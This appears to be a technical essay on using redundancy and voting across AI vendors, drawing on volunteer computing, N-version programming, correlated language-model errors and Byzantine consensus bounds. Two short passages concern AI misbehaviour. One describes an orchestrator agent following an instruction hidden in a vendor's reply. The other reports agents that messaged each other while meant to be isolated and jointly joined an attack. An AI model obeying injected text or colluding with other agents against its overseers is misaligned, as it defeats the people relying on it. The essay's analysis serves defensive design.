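Counting results as matching when they agree within a tolerance weakens the guarantee slightly. When enough results agree, the server picks one of them as the official result. At least one comes from a correct computer, but the server may pick another, so the official result is only guaranteed to be within the tolerance of a correct one. That is good enough for many measurements, but a one-day tolerance on payment dates could mean a late payment.

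In many physical simulations, tiny rounding differences grow until the final results differ too much to be matched within any sensible tolerance. BOINC handles this with "homogeneous redundancy", which sorts computers into classes by operating system and processor so that the machines in one class compute identical results. After sending a job to one machine, the server sends further copies only to machines of the same class. Projects can also require every copy to use the same version of the program, since a version for graphics chips may give valid results that do not match the ordinary version's.

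This makes comparison easier but makes the copies of a job less independent, because a flaw in one type of processor can affect all of them. A buyer who chose vendors that all run the same language model would face a similar trade-off, because the vendors' answers would match more often, including when they were wrong. The benefit would be smaller than in BOINC, because two runs of the same language model may not produce the same words.

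Matching answers are weaker evidence that vendors did the work when the answer is easy to guess. Anderson gives the example of testing numbers to see if they are prime. If almost none are, a cheat can return "not prime" every time without doing the work, and two such cheats will agree. He recommends adding output that depends on intermediate steps of the calculation. A company that asks only whether a payment is conditional has the same problem, and could ask vendors to return the words in the notice that state the condition.

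### Repeating less of the work

Running every job twice halves the computing power available. BOINC can avoid most of this loss through "adaptive replication". For each computer and program version, the server counts how many results in a row have agreed with another machine's. Once the count passes a threshold, the server starts running some jobs on that computer alone, and the probability of sending out a second copy falls towards zero as the count rises. According to Anderson, the total work is then close to that of running each job once, and the rate of wrong results stays low even if some volunteers are malicious.

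Kondo, Araujo and colleagues (2006) provide evidence on how far one can rely on such a record in *Characterizing Result Errors in Internet Desktop Grids*. They ran a measurement program through BOINC on about 4,400 computers for three months and analysed the roughly 600 that had contributed more than a week of processor time. On average, 0.22% of a computer's results were wrong, and the worst computer got 9.8% wrong. About 35% of the computers returned at least one wrong result, and the worst tenth of these produced 70% of the errors.

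Excluding that worst tenth would have removed most errors and lost less than 5% of the useful work. Excluding every computer that ever made an error would have lost about 40%. But a computer's past errors did not reliably predict its future ones. Only about half of the computers that erred in one week also erred in the next, and a computer could go for days without an error and then produce many. Kondo and colleagues conclude that methods based on a computer's record may be less effective than majority voting.

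An AI vendor's record could go out of date even faster, because the vendor can replace its language model overnight. BOINC keeps a separate count for each program version, which is possible because BOINC sends out the program itself. An A2A buyer has only the version number the vendor chooses to put on its card.

The 0.22% figure is also probably too low. Kondo and colleagues detected errors by checking each file's format and whether its values were physically possible, and they acknowledge that a wrong but plausible result would have passed, as would the date 29 March.

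### When *f* is only a guess

The bounds treat *f* as a firm limit on each job, but a buyer is more likely to know roughly how often vendors are wrong. Sarmenta (2001), in *Volunteer Computing*, worked out what voting achieves in that case when some volunteers may be saboteurs. He assumes that the master, the computer that hands out jobs and collects results, is trustworthy. He also assumes that each result is wrong with probability φ, independently of the others, and, to be cautious, that wrong results always match each other.

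If the master requires *m* matching results, it never needs more than 2*m* − 1, which is the same as *f* + 1 matches out of 2*f* + 1. The bad results win if they number at least *m* out of 2*m* − 1, so the probability of accepting a wrong result is

ε = Σ C(2*m* − 1, *j*) φ^*j* (1 − φ)^(2*m* − 1 − *j*), summed from *j* = *m* to 2*m* − 1,

where C(2*m* − 1, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* results are wrong. For two matches out of three, this is 3φ²(1 − φ) + φ³. The formula gives these numbers of wrong results per million accepted:

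| Share of replies that are wrong | 2 matches of up to 3 | 3 of up to 5 | 6 of up to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 12 | 0.08 | under 0.001 |
| 1% | 298 | 10 | under 0.001 |
| 5% | 7,250 | 1,160 | 6 |
| 20% | 104,000 | 58,000 | 12,000 |

Voting therefore works best when the vendors are already reliable. At the error rate that Kondo and colleagues measured, requiring two matching results lowers the rate to about 12 per million. If a fifth of replies are wrong, requiring six matches still leaves an error rate above 1%. All these figures assume that errors are independent. Kondo and colleagues' measurements of home computers support that assumption, but it is far less certain for AI vendors.

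Sarmenta proposed spot-checks as an alternative to more voting. The master occasionally sends a worker a job for which it already has the correct result. If the worker gets it wrong, the master discards all of that worker's earlier results and, where possible, bars it from further work. Sarmenta also combined spot-checks with voting in a method that estimates the probability that each result is right from the number of matching results and the workers' spot-check records. The master repeats a job until this estimate passes a threshold.

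In *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation*, Sarmenta tested this on 200 simulated workers, with each run covering ten batches of 10,000 jobs. With 20% saboteurs, the combined method reduced the error rate to one in a million and took about three times as much work as doing each job once. Extrapolating from smaller tests, he estimated that majority voting alone would have taken more than 32 times as much.

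A company could run spot-checks with old notices whose payment dates it has already confirmed. But in Sarmenta's simulations each saboteur has a constant chance of returning a bad result, whereas a vendor's errors may depend on the notice. A vendor that reads most notices correctly but misreads those that mention both delivery and acceptance will pass most spot-checks and still get a new notice of that kind wrong. Barring a vendor is also of little use if it can return under another name.

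### Can a wrong answer count as a crash?

In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) apply redundant execution to language models. Their system breaks a task into small steps and gives each step to five agents that use models from different companies. Software converts the outputs into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones. If the largest group holds at least 60% of the outputs, a language model picks the best answer in it. Otherwise the system adds four agents at a time, up to 13 in total.

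The paper justifies using 2*f* + 1 agents by "treating model errors as crash faults (incorrect but not adversarial)". It refers to Paxos and Raft, two widely used agreement protocols that tolerate *f* crashes with 2*f* + 1 replicas.

However, a crashed replica sends nothing, while a mistaken model sends an answer that looks like any other. Paxos and Raft need 2*f* + 1 replicas so that any two groups of *f* + 1 share a member and decisions survive when some replicas go silent. The votes are not used to check the replicas' calculations, because the fault model assumes that no replica calculates wrongly. If model errors were crashes, the company could hire *f* + 1 vendors and take the first reply, but it would then have accepted vendor C's wrong answer, 29 March, whenever vendor C was the fastest.

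An error amounts to a crash only when the recipient can detect it, a case Sarmenta describes. Parallel computers have long used checksums, short codes computed from the data, to find and discard corrupted results. A company can similarly reject a reply that lacks a required field or contains an amount that isn't in the notice. In the earlier formula, a wrong vendor whose reply is rejected counts as a silent one, so it adds one vendor to the required number instead of two. But a well-formed reply with the wrong date will pass such a check.

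The paper's figure of 2*f* + 1 is nevertheless right for a single trusted collector. With five agents and at most two wrong, three matching answers must include a right one. This holds even if the two wrong agents are malicious and collude, so Patel and colleagues do not need to assume that errors are harmless. They do need to assume that at most two of the five agents are wrong and that the collector can reliably recognise matching answers.

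The system also needs to be able to refuse an answer. If no group of outputs reaches 60% by the time there are 13 agents, it takes the largest group anyway. With a split of five, four and four, it would accept an answer that only five agents support, although up to six of the 13 may be wrong under the 2*f* + 1 rule. BOINC marks such a job as failed, which is safer when a wrong payment costs more than a late one.

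Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million steps, the standard the system is named after, for agents that are each wrong 5% of the time. Their appendix derives this figure from the binomial formula Sarmenta uses, but that formula gives about 1.0 per million for 13 agents. Neither number fits a system that starts with five agents and adds more only when the vote is close. Such a system accepts a wrong answer immediately if four or five of the first five agents give it. If errors are independent and wrong answers match, as in the table above, this happens about 30 times per million steps.

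The result is also very sensitive to shared errors. Patel and colleagues give a formula for correlated errors and report a correlation of 0.08 between models from different companies. With that value, the formula gives about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the headline figure.

### When the buyer's own software is an agent

Everything so far depends on the buyer's side working correctly. In many AI systems, a language-model agent called the orchestrator writes the instructions, sends them out and decides what to do with the replies. Patel and colleagues' system uses one language model to divide the task into steps and another to choose the final wording.

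Suppose the orchestrator summarises the notice and tells every vendor that payment is due thirty days after *delivery*. All of them correctly return 29 March, and the vote is unanimous. If the orchestrator makes this kind of mistake on one task in a hundred, about one result in a hundred will be wrong, whether the company hires three vendors or thirty. The orchestrator can also spoil a good vote by miscounting, or by following an instruction that a vendor has hidden in its reply.

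The simplest remedy is to have an ordinary program do these jobs instead of the agent. The program can send every vendor the original notice with a fixed instruction, convert the dates to a standard format and count them. It may have bugs, but it will not treat a sentence in a vendor's reply as an instruction to change the count. This works less well for the conditions field, where deciding whether two sentences match may require a language model.

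A company that can't do without an orchestrator could run several, but they would have to agree on which instruction to send and which result to use, so the larger bound applies to them. To tolerate one faulty orchestrator when delays are unknown, the company needs four orchestrators, in addition to the three vendors it needs to tolerate one faulty vendor. With signed messages and known delays, three orchestrators are enough.

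Even four orchestrators may each write a different summary of the notice. The protocol will make them agree on one, but ordinary validity does not require that summary to be accurate. Something must also act on their decision. If the bank pays only when two orchestrators have signed the same instruction, the company is relying on the bank's software to count the signatures correctly.

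## Twenty-seven programs from one specification, and whether separate suppliers fail separately

Every replica count in the bounds depends on *f*, and the guarantee holds as long as at most *f* replicas are faulty, even if those replicas plan every lie together. The proofs therefore do not require vendors to fail independently, though it is a common mistake to think they do. He and Yu (2026) make this mistake in *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, a design in which several AI validators vote on changes to cloud systems, when they write that classical Byzantine fault tolerance "assumes independent node failures". A month later, in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, they correctly wrote that Byzantine replicas may collude and that "no independence is assumed".

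Independence matters when the buyer chooses *f*. Castro and Liskov assumed that PBFT's servers fail independently because this makes it unlikely that many fail at once. Suppose each vendor misreads one notice in twenty. If the misreadings are independent, two or more of four vendors misread the same notice about 14 times in a thousand, which violates the assumption *f* = 1. With seven vendors and *f* = 2, the assumption fails on about 4 notices in a thousand, and with ten vendors and *f* = 3, on about 1. If all the vendors misread the same notices, it fails on 50 in a thousand, however many vendors the company hires.

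A company can plan for dependence it knows about. If A and B run the same model, the company can set *f* = 2 and hire enough vendors to survive both failing at once. Hidden dependence is more dangerous because it leads the company to set *f* too low.

### The launch interceptor experiment

N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and L. Chen described in 1977, relies on independence between programs. Several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions on every input and takes the majority output. Some systems used two versions and stopped if they differed. A disagreement disconnected the system that controlled the wing's slats and flaps on the Airbus A310, and turned the signals red on Swedish railways around Gothenburg. Requiring both versions to agree applies the rule that *f* + 1 vendors must all match, and it gives no protection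 when both programs make the same mistake.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the first experiment designed to test whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write the same program, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The task came from an aerospace company. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile.

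The outputs were easy to compare because each program returned 241 true-or-false results per input. Rounding had caused false disagreements in an earlier experiment with the same task, so Knight and Leveson gave every student the same function for comparing decimal numbers. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another and answered questions by e-mail. To be accepted, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program got a different set, so that the tests would not filter out errors that several programs shared.

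Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and checked the results against a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 700 inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656.

To see how many shared failures independence would produce, let *p*ᵢ be the failure rate of program *i*. The probability that no program fails on an input is

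*P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)...(1 − *p*₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one fails is

*P*₁ = *P*₀ × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + ... + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)].

The probability that at least two programs fail is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁, or about 126 inputs in a million, but Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. If the failures were independent, the count would have a standard deviation of about 11, so the observed count was about 100 standard deviations too high (the test statistic was 100.51). A statistic above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

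The expected figures in the table and the observed figure in its last row are calculated from the failure counts Knight and Leveson published.

| Event, per million inputs | Expected if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of the 27 programs fail | 126 | 1,255 |
| At least three of the 27 fail | under 1 | 704 |
| At least two fail in an average group of three | 1 | 37 |

Voting still helped. An average group of three lost its majority on 37 inputs, while an average single program failed on about 700. But if the programs had failed independently, the group should have failed only once.

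Programs written at two universities on opposite sides of the country still failed on some of the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them too. If the two programs had failed independently, they would probably have had no failures in common.

### Why people who never met fail on the same inputs

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. One shared fault arose in deciding whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students measured the angle at one of the points, which is either 0 or 180 degrees when the points are in line, but forgot the case of 180. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The specification was clear, but the students had not thought through the geometry. Vendor C's error of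 counting thirty days from delivery is a similarly easy mistake to make.

Programs can also fail together without containing the same mistake. Knight and Leveson found many shared failures caused by apparently unrelated faults in different parts of the code that happened to affect the same inputs. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examines these faults further. Four programs made the same mistake of treating comparing the cosines of two angles as equivalent to comparing the angles, but this made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times.

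Eckhardt and Lee had given a general explanation in 1985, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Some inputs are harder than others, and they are hard for everyone. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a program chosen at random from all those people might write fails on input *x*. Two programs written separately both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is

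E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate if failures were independent. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than that, even if their programmers have nothing in common.

Suppose one notice in ten mentions both delivery and acceptance, and each vendor has an even chance of misreading it but never misreads the other nine. Each vendor then misreads 5% of notices. If their errors were independent, two given vendors would both misread 0.25% of notices, but in this example they both misread 2.5%. If vendors all make the same mistake when they err, a majority of three is wrong on half of the notices that mention both terms, or 5% of all notices, which is the same error rate as a single vendor's.

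Voting makes errors more frequent if most vendors misread the hard notices. When each vendor has a 70% chance of misreading a hard notice, a majority vote of three vendors gets 78% of them wrong. The error rate approaches 100% as more vendors are added.

Language models show the same pattern. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) compares Llama-3-8B-Instruct from Meta with Gemma-7B from Google on 128 mathematics problems. The two models' success rates over repeated attempts at each problem had a correlation of 0.80. On 38 of the problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time, so a vote between them would have had almost no right answers to count. Both are small, older models, and stronger ones would find other problems hard.

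### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, argued that better development methods would have avoided most of the shared failures. Knight and Leveson quote their critics and answer them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics pointed to an experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which programmers wrote six versions in six languages. Of the 82 faults that the researchers removed before accepting the programs, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson objected to counting identical faults because a voter compares outputs, and different faults can make the same output wrong. They found no sign in the published papers that anyone had tested whether the UCLA programs failed independently.

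The critics also called the Virginia and Irvine programs casual classroom work. Knight and Leveson answered with failure rates: 0.0007 on average for their programs, against 0.27 for those in an earlier experiment of Kelly's. (They admitted that the comparison may be unfair, because Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs.)

Another objection was that a six-page specification left little room for the programs to differ, whereas the UCLA one ran to 64 pages. Knight and Leveson said theirs was short because they had left out everything about *how* to solve the problem. The UCLA specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, partly so that the versions could be compared at intermediate steps, and this made the programs more alike. Detailed instructions on how to read a notice would have the same effect on AI vendors.

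Joseph objected that Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failed whenever two versions failed, even though it produces a wrong result only if the two make similar errors. They replied that a system that produces no result has failed too. Both points are right, and they correspond to the buyer's two conditions, safety and liveness. Matching errors threaten safety because they can give a wrong date two votes. If B returns 29 March and C returns 1 April, no wrong date gets two votes, but liveness is at risk because the company can't reach a quorum of two unless another vendor supplies a second vote for 2 April.

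The strongest support for Knight and Leveson came from a larger study led by NASA, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Four universities produced 20 programs, which the researchers ran on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the group, which included Kelly, used methods close to those of the UCLA experiment and still found that the programs did not fail independently. Voting among three versions lowered the average failure rate thirtyfold, from 0.006 to 0.0002.

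Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem. They did not say that N-version programming was useless, and their own figures show that it helped. They objected to calculating a system's reliability on the assumption of independence and then trusting lives to the result.

Testing cannot easily show whether a particular group of programs fails independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the very high levels of reliability that life-critical software needs. An ordinary buyer has a similar problem. If the company checks 1,000 old notices and never finds two given vendors wrong on the same one, it can be 95% confident only that both are wrong on fewer than about three notices in 1,000.

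### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models have made it easy to produce many versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are trying N-version programming again. A company that sends one notice to four AI vendors does much the same with answers instead of programs. It needs to know how often the vendors are wrong at the same time, and how often their wrong answers match.

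Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured the second of these in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one run by Hugging Face. For each pair of models, they took the questions both had got wrong and counted how often both had picked the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
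|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On HELM, 97.5% of pairs matched more often than they would by random guessing, and on Hugging Face all of them did. Random guessing is a low standard, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others and even unrelated models would tend to choose it. But a quorum of two accepts a matching wrong answer regardless of why the models matched.

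Choosing different developers helped less than one might expect. In Kim and colleagues' statistical model, which adjusts for accuracy, two models from the same company matched on more of their shared errors than two from different companies, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and about 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy made a larger difference on HELM, where the statistical model predicts that two models from different companies will match on about 60% of their shared errors if both have average accuracy, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

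This does not mean a buyer should prefer weak models, because accurate models make fewer errors and two of them can therefore be wrong together on fewer questions. But the errors that remain are more likely to match, and a buyer who counts votes will not notice them.

Using another language model to check the replies has a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because their wrong answers were marked correct when they matched the judge's own. The effect was often stronger for models from the judge's own company.

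*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all got the same 160 questions wrong on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test of more than 12,000 questions. No quorum of these models could have produced the right answer to those 160. If the models had guessed at random among the nine wrong options, the most popular one would have attracted about 23% of them. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100%, which means that on some questions all 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

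### How much more models help

Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, worked out how far adding models can reduce errors when the errors are correlated. They give each model *j* a hidden score for each question,

*Z*ⱼ = √ρ *U* + √(1 − ρ) ξⱼ,

where *U* is a random term that all the models share and ξⱼ is the model's own. Both follow a standard normal distribution. The model answers wrongly if its score falls below a threshold, which Turkmen and colleagues set to give the model its actual error rate. The number ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores of two models. At zero the models err independently, and at one, models with the same error rate get exactly the same questions wrong. The shared term *U* does the same work as difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, since a low value makes every model more likely to fail.

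As the number of models grows, their own terms average out but *U* remains. If every model has error rate ε and every pair has correlation ρ, the error of even the best possible rule for combining their answers approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Turkmen and colleagues estimated the correlation ρ for 12 models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They turned 4,183 questions into 8,366 yes-or-no questions by asking whether a given option was the correct answer. The average correlation was 0.55. It was about 0.7 to 0.8 between models in the same family and about 0.4 to 0.5 between the families they recommend combining. The table applies the formula to vendors that are each wrong 5% of the time.

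| Correlation ρ | Lowest error with unlimited vendors |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0% |
| 0.45 (different families) | 0.7% |
| 0.55 (average) | 1.3% |
| 0.75 (same family) | 2.9% |

Three vendors with independent errors would also reach 0.7% by majority vote, so at a correlation of 0.45, an unlimited number of vendors would be about as reliable as three independent ones. The correlations come from models that were wrong much more than 5% of the time, so they may not apply exactly to better vendors or other tasks.

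The measured gains were small too. GPT-5-chat, the most accurate of the 12 models, was wrong on about 17% of the medical questions. The best combination Turkmen and colleagues found used five models and was wrong on 16.3%. They chose the models and fitted the rule for combining answers using questions whose correct answers they already knew, an advantage many buyers lack.

Their results support mixing developers, as long as the models are good. Picking the most accurate models regardless of family gave four OpenAI models in a row and an error of 17.0%. A method that penalised similarity too heavily brought in weak models, and its error levelled off at about 17.3%. The best group of five had two OpenAI models and one each from Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot and Google.

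Any two wrong answers to the same yes-or-no question always match. A payment date has more possible wrong values, but a careless reader of the notice would probably arrive at one of only a few wrong dates.

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) tested polling on five benchmarks with no convenient way to check answers. Polling did not consistently improve accuracy, even when they used 25 times as much computing as a single answer requires. They contrast this with mathematics and programming, where extra attempts help because a checker can reject wrong candidates.

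*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) comes closer to the company's notice. It tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. A buyer may not know in advance which model is best, so the vote could still be more accurate than a model chosen arbitrarily.

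The vote's 15.7% failure rate matters more for the bounds. With 15 vendors, the 2*f* + 1 rule assumes that at most seven are wrong, but at least eight models must have failed on each question where the vote failed. Although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, counting votes could not always identify it.

Agreement between different models can be useful when their errors differ. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tests ways to choose the best of 12 solutions written by one model, Qwen3-235B. On every benchmark that still left room for improvement, agreement across several models worked better than every other method except one that used the correct answers. On one benchmark it scored 56.7, compared with 36.7 for choosing Qwen3-235B's most common answer. On another the gain was only about half a point. The paper attributes the advantage to models making different errors.

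This is compatible with the results on law and medicine. A calculation that goes wrong can produce almost any number, so mistaken models often disagree and the right answer stands out. A multiple-choice question or a notice with two dates in it has only a few tempting wrong answers, so mistaken models are more likely to agree. The buyer benefits when mistakes are scattered, which depends on the task as well as on the models.

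These measurements don't cover the latest models. The newest OpenAI model that Turkmen and colleagues tested was GPT-5-chat, from 2025, and Kim and colleagues' leaderboards are older. Newer models will be wrong less often, but Kim and colleagues' finding about accuracy gives no reason to expect that the errors these models still make will be more varied.

### When two names stand for one source of failure

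The HELM data include Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3 from Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses. A buyer would probably have counted them as two vendors. Both models got the answer wrong on roughly 3,100 questions, about 22% of the total, and they chose the same wrong option on all but about four of these (99.87%). Two of Meta's Llama models that share a base matched on 97%.

Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models. One company reselling the other's model would produce this pattern, but the result doesn't prove that this happened. Whatever the cause, a buyer who asked both would have received almost no independent evidence from the second, and could not have known this from the company names.

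A buyer can run the same comparison on its own vendors, using questions with known answers. Suppose two vendors are both wrong on 20 multiple-choice questions and give the same wrong answer every time. If they matched on each question with the 60% probability typical of HELM, they would match on all 20 about four times in 100,000, so the buyer would have good reason to treat them as one fault domain. Different answers are weaker evidence that vendors fail separately, because two vendors can run the same model with different instructions and tools.

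Agents from a single developer can fail together on a much larger scale. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents from one developer had joined an attack the month before. A system that counted each agent as a separate replica would have tolerated at most 399 faulty agents under the 3*f* + 1 bound, and at most 599 under the 2*f* + 1 rule.

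The agents shared a developer, but they had also exchanged messages when they were supposed to be isolated. The number that joined is not enough to determine how much each factor contributed. About 500 agents did not take part, so sharing a developer did not make them all behave alike. Keeping vendors from communicating would stop one agent from recruiting another, but it would not remove weaknesses the agents already share from training.

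## Financial notices and blockchain judges as attempts to make unstructured answers comparable

A buyer has to decide which replies give the same answer before it can count votes. PBFT and similar systems avoid this problem because their replicas are deterministic and return identical results. He and Yu point out that these systems also rely on strict, deterministic rules to decide whether a proposed change is valid. Neither condition holds for AI agents that describe a financial notice in their own words.

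Vendors A and B worded the insurance condition differently, and if the notice had contained two conditions, they might have listed them in a different order. Their answers could also differ in scope, with A giving only the condition on payment and B adding that the thirty days run from acceptance. All these replies would be correct, but a program that compares text would treat them as conflicting and might never find a quorum.

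Correct answers can differ even when one model writes them all. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs in which OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote test cases for the same 43 software requirements. The success rate was close to 96% each time, but the valid test cases could differ between runs. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each answer is a single letter. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that it is trivial to tell whether two answers to such questions are the same.

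### One model, one prompt, several texts

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the software should always take the most probable token, so repeating a prompt should reproduce the text exactly.

In practice, a language model often gives different outputs when the same prompt is repeated. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that, on exact repeats at temperature zero, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. Small changes to the prompts raised these figures to 57% and 27%. This matters to a buyer because each vendor will add its own instructions to the notice.

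The final answer can be more stable than the text around it. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of language models taking a graduate economics exam, describes sending one question twice to DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Both runs reached the same correct answer, but their derivations differed, and one used about 13% more reasoning tokens. The requests set the temperature to zero, which has no effect on this model according to DeepSeek's documentation. GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

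Much of the variation comes from how companies serve their models. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch size changes with the load. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), calls this changing batch size the main reason hosted models are nondeterministic. A different batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. At temperature zero, this matters only when two tokens are almost tied, but once one token changes, the model continues from a different text.

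*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts on several types of processor. They were negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. The model's output is therefore least repeatable when more than one token is plausible. If a vendor's model gives similar probabilities to counting from delivery and counting from acceptance, the date it returns may depend on how busy the server was.

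The type of task matters as well. In the financial tests in *LLM Output Drift* (2025), models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave the same output every time at temperature zero, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5% of the time. At a temperature of 0.2, one of the small models, Qwen2.5 7B, still wrote identical database queries every time. When it had to answer from retrieved documents, its consistency fell to 56%. Reading a contract notice is closer to the document task. (Consistency is also no evidence of accuracy, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.)

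### The cost of identical output

Whoever runs a model can make it deterministic. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes doing this in SGLang, a program for serving language models, by using calculations whose results don't depend on batch size. This slowed inference by about 34% on average, compared with 61.5% in Thinking Machines Lab's earlier version. The buyer doesn't run the servers, so it would have to persuade each vendor to accept the slowdown.

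For four vendors to return identical text, they would also need the same model version, the same prompt and compatible software. A difference between their replies would then be evidence of tampering or a breakdown, as in PBFT. But the vendors would also all misread the task in the same way. BOINC accepts a weaker form of this trade-off when it sends copies of a task to similar machines.

A buyer who wants separate readings of a notice therefore has to accept differing texts and find some other way to compare them.

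### How the number of possible answers raises the bound

Ordinary validity restricts the result only when all correct participants start with the same value. A stricter rule always requires the result to be some correct participant's starting value. Neiger (1994) showed in *Distributed Consensus Revisited* that the number of participants this requires, *n*, depends on the number of possible values, *m*. With known delays, *n* must be greater than 3*f* if there are only two possible values, and greater than *mf* if there are three or more. *Efficient Player-Optimal Protocols for Strong and Differential Consensus* (Fitzi and Garay, 2003) gives efficient protocols that meet this bound.

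Suppose that four vendors choose among four possible dates, that at most one vendor is faulty, and that each returns a different date. Whichever date the group chooses may have come from the faulty vendor, which followed the protocol except that it made up its date. Further discussion cannot rule this out. With a fifth vendor, at least two must choose the same date, and at least one of those two is not faulty.

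If *n* is at most *mf*, the replies can be split so that no answer has more than *f* backers, and any of those answers may be fabricated. If *n* is greater than *mf*, at least one answer must have *f* + 1 or more backers.

| Possible answers (*m*) | Participants needed for *f* = 1 | Participants needed for *f* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (yes or no) | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 31 (a day in one month) | 32 | 63 |
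| 365 (a day in one year) | 366 | 731 |

The smaller number for a single buyer, 2*f* + 1, depends on every correct vendor returning the same answer. If a notice has *k* defensible readings, correct vendors may return any of them, while faulty vendors may return anything or stay silent. To guarantee that some reading gets *f* + 1 votes, the buyer needs more than *kf* correct vendors, so *n* must be greater than (*k* + 1)*f*. The minimum is 2*f* + 1 vendors with one reading and 3*f* + 1 with two readings, such as the last day to send the money and the day by which it must arrive. Each additional reading requires another *f* vendors.

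Free text has no practical limit on the number of possible answers, so the stricter rule can't be guaranteed for raw sentences. This is the strongest argument for a canonical form, which reduces that number. If the company asks each vendor to pick one of three statements about the insurance condition, four vendors are enough to tolerate one fault. However, the three statements may not include the true condition.

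### Averaging answers as vectors

Patel and colleagues' system groups replies by turning each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A buyer might go further and average the vectors, so no two replies would have to match.

When the answer is a single number, the natural safety rule requires the result to lie between the smallest and largest values that correct participants supplied. Protocols that discard extreme values before averaging rely on this rule. It suits temperature readings better than payment dates. If correct vendors read the same notice and return 29 March and 2 April, the rule allows 31 March, which is wrong on either reading.

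Vaidya and Garg (2013) extended the rule to vectors in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*. The result has to be a weighted average of the correct participants' vectors. If each vector has *d* numbers and delays are known, exact agreement requires

*n* ≥ max(3*f* + 1, (*d* + 1)*f* + 1).

The number of participants needed depends on *d*, as an example with vectors of three numbers shows. Each vector is a point in space. Suppose there are four participants, at most one of them faulty, and their points form the corners of a pyramid with a triangular base. Nobody knows which participant is faulty, so whichever one is excluded, the result must be a weighted average of the other three and lie on the face they form. The result would have to lie on all four faces at once, but the four faces have no point in common. A fifth participant is therefore needed, although 3*f* + 1 is only four.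 In *d* dimensions the corresponding shape has *d* + 1 corners, so *d* + 1 participants are too few.

With (*d* + 1)*f* + 1 participants, Tverberg's geometric theorem guarantees that their vectors can be divided into *f* + 1 groups whose ranges overlap. Faulty participants can appear in at most *f* of these groups, so at least one group contains only correct participants, and any point in the overlap is an average of their vectors.

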